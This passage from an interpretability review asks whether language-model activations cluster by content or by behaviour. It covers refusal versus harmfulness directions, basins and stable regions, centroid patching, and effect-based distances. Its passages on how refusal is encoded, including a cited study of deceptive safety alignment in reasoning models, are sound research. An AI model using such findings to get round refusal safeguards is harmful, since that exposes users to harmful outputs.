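The chat format adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction. According to Zhao, Huang and colleagues, the activations group by whether the instruction is harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model refuses it at the end of the whole prompt.

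The position matters so much because of the chat format. At the end of the instruction, the next token is part of the format and is the same for every prompt, so similar next-token predictions can't explain why harmful prompts cluster there. Eventual refusal can't explain it either, because harmful prompts that the model answers are closer to harmful prompts it refuses than to harmless prompts. At the end of the whole prompt, the next token is the first word of the reply, which may be "Sorry" for one prompt and "Sure" for another.

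This result appears to contradict Rumbelow's. Both studies looked at the last token of the whole prompt, but Rumbelow found harmful prompts that the model answered among other harmful prompts, while Zhao, Huang and colleagues found them closer to harmless prompts that the model answered. The studies used different models, which may partly explain the difference. But both results could also hold in the same model, because a prompt can be close to a large cluster without having close neighbours in it.

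For example, suppose each activation has a refusal part, which is 1 if the model will refuse and −1 if it will answer, and a topic part of length 2, which points along a separate axis for each topic. There are ten harmful topics and ten harmless ones, all equally common. A harmful prompt that the model answers then has the following cosines:

| Compared with | Cosine |
|---|---|
| a refused harmful prompt on the same topic | 0.60 |
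| an answered harmless prompt | 0.20 |
| the average of all refused harmful prompts | −0.23 |
| the average of all answered harmless prompts | 0.38 |

The prompt's nearest neighbours include harmful prompts on the same topic, so a method with many small regions groups it by content. But averaging activations over ten topics shrinks the component that encodes topic and leaves the refusal component intact, so comparing the prompt with two large averages groups it by response. Applying both methods to the same activations would show whether this explains why their results differ.

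According to slides by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in Llama 2 has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the direction that separates refused from answered prompts. The model can evidently vary one almost independently of the other.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so their activations can be compared before the reasoning and before the answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this comparison in the last layer of three such models, using 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts. In a two-dimensional projection, the two kinds of prompts are only weakly separated just before the reasoning begins, but clearly separated just before the final answer. The paper suggests that the models distinguish harmful from benign requests more strongly at the later point.

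Next-token prediction offers a simpler explanation. Last-layer activations largely reflect the next token, and reasoning may begin with similar words for any request, while an answer may begin with either a refusal or help. By the time the answer begins, the model has also processed its own reasoning, which differs between harmful and benign requests. The projection hides any separation in the remaining dimensions, so harmful and benign prompts may be further apart at the start of the reasoning than they look.

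### What counts as behaviour

"Behaviour" means different things in these studies. For the exam questions, it is the choice of one of four letters. In the artificial languages, it is the correct label, whether or not the model predicts it. For harmful requests, it is a whole reply, which a judge or a text search classifies as a refusal or an answer.

The conclusion depends on how refusal is defined. In a forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers said they count refusals by searching replies for typical refusal words, but left open whether models represent declining to answer or only the production of those words. If models represent only the production of those words, the clusters at the end of the prompt reflect the next few tokens, not a decision about the whole reply.

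An analyst could test whether clusters reflect the opening word or the refusal to answer by comparing refusals that begin differently, such as "Sorry" and "I can't", with helpful replies that begin with "Sorry" because they correct an earlier mistake. If the helpful replies cluster with the refusals that begin with "Sorry", the clusters reflect the opening word. If all the refusals cluster together and the helpful replies don't join them, the clusters reflect the refusal to answer.

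Some measures of behaviour also overlap with meaning by definition. In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues gave eight instruction-tuned models two tasks with 5,000 English nouns. In one, the model chose the two words from a list of 16 that were most related to a given noun. In the other, it named five words it associated with the noun. The researchers counted two nouns as similar in behaviour if the model gave similar responses to them.

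For the choice task, these similarities had an average correlation of 0.43 with the centred cosines between the nouns' activations, compared with only 0.18 for free association. When the prompts focused on the noun itself, the match for the choice task was best about 30% of the way through the layers. Choosing related words is a judgement about meaning, so a high correlation is consistent with activations clustering either by meaning or by behaviour. But the two tasks gave very different results for the same nouns, partly because free association produces sparser data. Anyone claiming that activations cluster by behaviour therefore has to specify which behaviour and how it was measured.

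### Can tuning for a behaviour create a cluster by content?

Rumbelow's wholly harmful regions group prompts by content, but most harmful prompts fall into such regions only after instruction tuning. To learn to refuse harmful requests, a model has to distinguish them from harmless ones across very different topics. Training a model to refuse could therefore create a cluster defined by harmful content. Harmful prompts would belong to this cluster even when the model answers them, as Rumbelow found.

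A comparison between the two tuned models supports this. Rumbelow took the prompt that founded each Gemma region, found the Llama region containing it, and then found the Gemma region containing that Llama region's founding prompt. Averaged over all pairs of layers, this process returned to the starting region for 19% of the Gemma regions with only harmful prompts before tuning, and for 44% after it. Across all regions, the share fell slightly, from 34.5% to 32.4%. Tuning thus made the two models group harmful prompts more similarly, but not prompts in general.

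Maruyama and Pace found that fine-tuning Olmo 3 on instructions moved the directions for privacy violations and hate speech somewhat closer to the direction for harm in general, though the categories remained distinct. This shift would be expected if responding the same way to different kinds of harmful content makes their directions more similar.

The distinction probably exists in some form before tuning. Zhou, Yu and colleagues, in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained simple classifiers on models' activations and concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pre-training rather than alignment. A classifier can use a distinction that is too weak to determine which activations are neighbours. If harmfulness accounts for 5% of each activation's squared length, it adds 0.05 to the cosine between two harmful prompts on unrelated topics. If tuning raises that share to 40%, harmfulness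 adds 0.4, which can be enough to put the two in the same cluster.

The chat format may also explain part of the change. Rumbelow gave the untuned models prompts in a format they had seldom or never seen, and recorded activations at its last token. Little in an untuned model's training would lead it to gather information about the request at that token, whereas a tuned model has to begin its reply there. But better use of the format should affect benign prompts too, so it doesn't easily explain why the two models became more alike only in how they group harmful ones.

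Fine-tuning on exam questions, by contrast, created clusters by answer letter but did not make the early clusters match the subjects better. A question's subject doesn't help predict whether the answer is A, B, C or D, whereas a request's harmfulness helps predict whether the model should refuse. Tuning may therefore strengthen clusters by content only when the new behaviour depends on that content.

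Researchers could use a harmless behaviour to test directly whether tuning for a behaviour creates clusters by content. They could train one copy of a model to reply in rhyme to any question about ships, and a second copy to reply in rhyme to an equally large random set of questions. If tuning does create clusters by content, questions about ships should form a much clearer cluster in the first copy than in the second, and that cluster should include questions about ships that the first copy happens to answer in prose.

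## What happens when activations are moved between clusters

A cluster shows that a model produces similar activations for certain inputs, but not that later layers use the similarity. In the earlier toy model that adds two numbers, the inputs form two clusters that the model treats alike. Swapping an activation from one cluster for one from the other would reveal this, because the output would stay the same. In this kind of intervention, called patching, researchers run the model on a prompt, replace an activation partway through, and let the remaining layers continue from the new value.

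A test of whether clusters matter should compare moves of equal size, because almost any large change to an activation affects the output. Suppose that $y$ and $z$ are both 40 degrees from $x$, but only $y$ is in the same cluster as $x$. If patching in $z$ changes the next-token distribution much more than patching in $y$, the cluster boundary reflects a difference that the model uses. If the two changes are about equally large, the cluster label adds little information beyond the angle.

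### Stable regions

Janiak and colleagues looked for boundaries in the model's response without clustering anything. They took the last token's activations after the first layer, $A$ and $B$, from two prompts. They then patched mixtures of the two into the run on the first prompt and measured how far the last layer's activation moved:

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert .$$

Here $F$ is the remaining layers, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 (all $A$) to 1 (all $B$) in small steps. If the model responded equally to each step, $d$ would rise in a straight line.

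In Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues gradually moved the activation for "The house at the end of the street was very" toward the activation for the same words ending in "was in". The output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. They conclude that each activation lies in a stable region, where small changes have little effect, and that the jump marks the boundary. For two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, so they conclude that these activations probably share a region.

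The evidence for a shared region is weaker. The plots show $d(\alpha)/d(1)$, which always ends at 1, even if the output barely changes. Models with random weights also gave nearly straight lines, which Janiak and colleagues interpret as a sign that those models have no stable regions. To show that "mist" and "dust" share a region, one would also need to show that $d(1)$ is small for that pair.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions match semantic distinctions, but their examples fit differences in prediction at least as well. One of their "dissimilar" pairs is "And then she picked up the phone to call her" and the same sentence ending in "him". The two sentences mean nearly the same, but the model's top prediction is "mom" after the first and a full stop after the second. We would expect this on the shared-behaviour reading, but it is also built into the method, which finds boundaries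 by looking for changes in the output.

The experiments also used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books. The jumps became steeper as training went on and were steeper in larger models of the OLMo and Qwen2 families, up to 7 billion parameters. A two-dimensional slice through three activations in OLMo-7B showed a smooth gradient early in training and areas with increasingly sharp borders later. Regions therefore emerge and become better defined with training, but the experiments did not measure whether individual regions grow.

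Stable regions don't have to be discrete categories. An accurate model has to respond similarly to slight variations of the same input, so its output is likely to be somewhat insensitive to small changes in real activations, however it organises its representations.

### Boundaries depend on the direction

Mixing two activations in a straight line also shortens them. Halfway between two perpendicular activations of equal length, the norm is 29% lower. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this by rotating activations, which keeps their norms fixed. They found flat areas around real activations in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception.

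An activation can be rotated further in some directions than in others before the output starts to change substantially. Measured by KL divergence, rotations in the most sensitive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of those in the least sensitive. A clustering method with a fixed cosine threshold allows the same angle in every direction, so its boundaries can't closely match those of a stable region.

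Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also asked whether models are especially sensitive to directions that represent concepts. They built such directions from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and rotated activations towards either one concept or a mixture of two. They summarised the results with an exponent $p$. If $p = 2$, concept directions have no special status. If $p$ is larger, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go further before the output changes, by a factor of

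$$2^{1/2 - 1/p}$$

in the sine of the angle. They measured $p \approx 2.3$ for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. The factor is then only 1.05, so the preference for concept directions appears in all six models but is small.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved a point around a circle through two activations and recorded how fast the output of the next few layers changed. The layers draw nearby activations together where the output changes slowly and push them apart where it changes fast. Each real activation lay in a slow stretch, which the paper calls a basin, and a fast stretch, or barrier, separated the two. Pairs of artificial activations usually shared one basin, even when they were drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Barrier height distinguished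 real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.996.

This control uses matched random data, as in an earlier section, but tests the model's response instead of the clusters. It suggests that the offset and uneven variation don't fully explain the separation. However, the real pairs came from random places in random documents, so they seldom had much in common. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts. A direct test of clusters could compare pairs at the same angle to see whether barriers are higher between clusters than within them.

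Finlayson and colleagues then used the basins to steer Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. The usual method adds the same multiple of a Chinese-minus-English direction to every activation. Theirs chose a separate multiple for each activation, so that it landed at the centre of the next basin. The table gives the share of next tokens that were Chinese or clearly not Chinese (the rest, such as punctuation, could belong to either):

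| Amount added | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese | Other web text: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Same for all, tuned | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Aimed at the basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each activation | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming activations at the basin produced a share of Chinese tokens one to three percentage points higher than moving them all by a single tuned amount. Part of this gain may come from choosing the amount separately for each activation, which also helped in Aparin and Gaintseva's steering experiments, which didn't use basins. A fairer baseline would also choose a separate amount for each activation, but by a rule that ignores the basins.

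### Patching in a centroid

The k-means study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved activations between clusters directly. At the last token of a prompt, it replaced the activation $x$ after layer 20 with

$$x' = \mu + \lVert x - \mu \rVert\, \hat{c},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the dataset and $\hat{c}$ is the direction of another cluster's centroid from that mean. The new activation is therefore as far from the mean as the old one. The study changed only this one activation, but later tokens could still read it through attention.

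It shows two examples:

- A prompt of computer code ended in "import java", and the model would have continued with a package from the "java" family. The new centroid came from a cluster of the token "org" in similar lines of code. After patching, the model continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", which belongs after "org".
- Another prompt broke off mid-sentence at "was". After patching with the centroid of a cluster of sentence-final full stops, the model produced a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

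In both cases, the model continued as if the last token had been a typical member of the new cluster. The centroid therefore contains information that later layers can use. But both clusters consist mainly of one token, so this information could be the word's identity or its meaning. An activation that encodes "the current token is org" would have the same effect, whether or not the model groups such activations further.

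The study's three clusters for "in" would allow a stricter test. An analyst could take a prompt where "in" follows a verb and replace the activation at "in" with the centroid of the medical-text cluster. The token would stay the same, so if the output turned towards medicine, that would show that the centroid contains more than word identity. Two examples can't show how often patching works. Measuring that would require patching between many clusters and comparing the results with a control that moves activations equally far in random directions.

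Shafran and colleagues ran a larger test with their Gaussian regions in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. While the model continued the prompt "I think that", they moved activations part of the way towards a centroid:

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k .$$

Each of 250 centroids per setting was tested with 15 values of $\alpha$, and the value with the best results was kept. A language model rated the continuations on fluency and on whether they expressed the region's concept. The centroids' median score was about twice that of SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at one of the two Llama layers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

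Some cluster centroids raise the scores of words that share a theme, while others raise the scores of words likely to come next. The centroid of the region for film genres raised the scores of "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". The centroid of the "National" region raised those of "Association", "Institute" and "Museum", which often follow "National" but are not similar to it in meaning.

The choice of layer matters too, since the layers with the clearest clusters need not be those where interventions have the most effect.

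### Distances defined by effect

Instead of clustering activations by angle and then testing the clusters, researchers can build the model's behaviour into the distance itself. Three methods from 2026 do this in different ways:

| Method | What it compares | What counts as close |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher–Rao distance | contexts | similar next-token distributions |
| Susceptibility clusters | a context together with its next token | similar responses from the model's attention heads |
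| Continuation clusters | possible continuations of one prompt | similar meaning, produced by similar internal features |

The Fisher–Rao distance between two next-token distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p, q) = 2 \arccos \sum_v \sqrt{p(v)\,q(v)} .$$

Probabilities add up to 1, so their square roots form a vector of length 1. Every next-token distribution is therefore a point on a unit sphere with one dimension per token, and the distance between two distributions is twice the angle between their points. Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) in one context and (0.5, 0.5) in another. The cosine of the angle is $\sqrt{0.45} + \sqrt{0.05} = 0.894$, so the distance is 0.93. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to $\pi$ for distributions with no token in common. The breakfast prompts should be near the upper end of this range and the "Paris" prompts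 near the lower end.

This distance doesn't depend on the coordinates a model uses internally, so it also allows comparisons between models. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) used it to rank pairs of contexts from near to far in ten models. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 between models, compared with 0.62 when Picozzi used middle-layer activations. The high agreement is expected, since all ten models learned to predict similar text, and it doesn't show that activations cluster by prediction in any of them.

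Picozzi then compared the models' shared ranking with that of a sentence encoder, a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The correlation was highest, at 0.44, for prompts whose next token answers a factual question. Controlling for surface similarity between the texts reduced it to 0.23. So contexts with similar predictions tend to be similar in meaning, but the relationship is loose even for these prompts.

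The same approach can measure small changes in a middle layer. If $\delta$ is a small change to an activation, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta ,$$

where the matrix $G$ combines how much $\delta$ moves the final activation with how much that movement changes the probabilities. In 99 tests on 11 models, the actual divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one. An analyst could use $G$ to decide which nearby activations differ in ways that matter to the output. Over longer distances it could mislead, because inside a stable region $G$ predicts a small effect even when a slightly longer move would cross the boundary.

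Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, cluster pairs consisting of a context $x$ and the token $y$ that follows it. They estimate how each attention head would respond if the pair became slightly more common in the training data. To do this, they sample many small variations of the trained weights $w$ and compute, for each head $C$, the susceptibility

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big].$$

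Here $\ell_{xy}$ is the model's loss when it predicts $y$ after $x$, $L$ is its average loss, and $\phi_C$ is a quantity that reflects the state of head $C$. Two pairs are close if their susceptibilities are similar across all heads.

This produced 510 clusters among 780,000 pairs in Pythia-14M, a very small model. The clusters often separate different uses of the same token. For example, an opening bracket in a function call and one before a multiple-choice option belong to different clusters. Other clusters group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. A few follow a topic, such as months and seasons, but most of the paper's examples reflect grammar or formatting. This suggests that activations with similar effects, by this measure, mostly come from tokens with similar functions in the text.

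About half of the clusters (50.8%) matched a feature of an SAE trained on Pythia-70M, which suggests that they are not just a product of the clustering method. Gordon and colleagues also found that the clusters held together in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But clustering the larger models from scratch gave only 241 to 358 clusters, and the results depend on settings such as how well separated a cluster has to be. All the models belong to one family, so it is unclear whether the findings extend to others.

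In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) compare different answers to the same question. They sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B for each of 300 ambiguous questions and described each answer in two ways. The first is a sentence embedding, which captures the answer's meaning. The second is a list of the internal features that are active while the model reads the question, with how strongly each one raises the scores of the answer's tokens.

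The two descriptions often don't match. Clusters that are well separated by meaning can overlap heavily by internal features, and vice versa. Cho, Roh and Kim therefore form clusters that are reasonably tight in both. For a question about who sang a certain song, three broad clusters differed in style, such as a plain answer naming a solo artist or a longer one about a band. The artists' names varied widely within each cluster, even though the name is the answer to the question.

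The clusters were tested by taking one typical answer from each, strengthening or weakening the five or ten features most responsible for it, and measuring how the scores of the cluster's answers changed. The correlation between the strength of the intervention and its effect was 0.21 to 0.39 for the joint clusters and −0.13 to 0.05 for clusters based on meaning alone.

The interventions can affect answers even when the correlation is near zero, because weakening and strengthening the features can both lower the scores. In one typical setting, fully weakening the features lowered the scores of the meaning-based clusters by 0.72, and doubling the features lowered them by 0.77. The comparison favours the joint clusters by design, because their members share the features that the test manipulates. Even so, it shows that answers with similar meanings can depend on different features.

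### Features that look alike

Individual features can be misleading in the same way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in one of its models that both respond to the word "green" and directly promote "green" tokens. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second did nothing. In later layers, the first feeds features for naming colours, while the second feeds features for numerical colour codes. When asked for green's colour code, the model gave the code for blue if the second feature was suppressed.

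Anthropic then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change the model's answer when suppressed. The table shows the average rank it gave to the right feature, where 0 is perfect and random guessing would give 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Texts, and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
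| Texts, and its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The texts that activate a feature were barely more useful than guessing, though the features in each group had been chosen to look alike. Connections helped, but most of the uncertainty remained. These results cover only ten groups and are preliminary, as Anthropic says. They still matter for clusters, because people usually name a cluster by reading its most typical texts, the kind of evidence that helped least here.

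### Activations that the model would never produce

Patching can also mislead because the new activation, such as a rescaled centroid, may be unlike anything the model produces itself. Suppose each member of a cluster has length one and consists of a shared part of length 0.6 and an individual part of length 0.8, with the individual parts pointing in unrelated directions. Averaging many members cancels the individual parts and leaves the shared part. Scaling this average back to length one makes the shared part 1.67 times as long as in any real member, so patching it in can have a stronger effect than patching in a real member.

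Models respond differently to artificial activations than to real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) combined SAE features into activations that resembled real ones in their sparsity and in the angles between features. The model's output was less stable around these activations than around real ones. Finlayson and colleagues found that real activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, whereas artificial ones with the same mean and covariance often shrink. At the best layer, this difference separated the two kinds with an AUROC of at least 0.965 in each of three models.

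Later layers may also undo part of a patch, which would make a cluster look less important than it is. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the component of the stream along an injected direction decayed exponentially over the following layers. Dilution by new vectors would leave that component unchanged on average, so the later layers must have added vectors that oppose it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports that later layers can partly repair changes confined to the few directions it describes as closest to the prediction. Small changes spread over thousands of other directions could affect the next token as much as completely scrambling four of those closest to the prediction.

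Tests of centroid patching also need a carefully chosen random baseline, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions may hardly affect the output, and patching could then look important even when the cluster has no special role. Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that the effect of replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction no longer looks abnormally large when compared with a better choice of random directions. In earlier experiments, the replacement had changed the output far more than a random change of the same size, which seemed to reveal a serious flaw in SAEs.

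Using a real activation, such as an exemplar, avoids the exaggerated centroid. But the combination can still be unnatural, because the patched activation comes from one text and the tokens before it come from another. Prompts that differ only in their last token avoid this, because the earlier tokens have identical activations in both runs. Replacing the last token's activation with the one from the other prompt then reproduces exactly what the model would have computed for that prompt, and only mixtures of the two activations are artificial. The breakfast prompts have this form, so a researcher could use them to test whether "a" and "an" lie in different stable regions even though the sentences mean the same.
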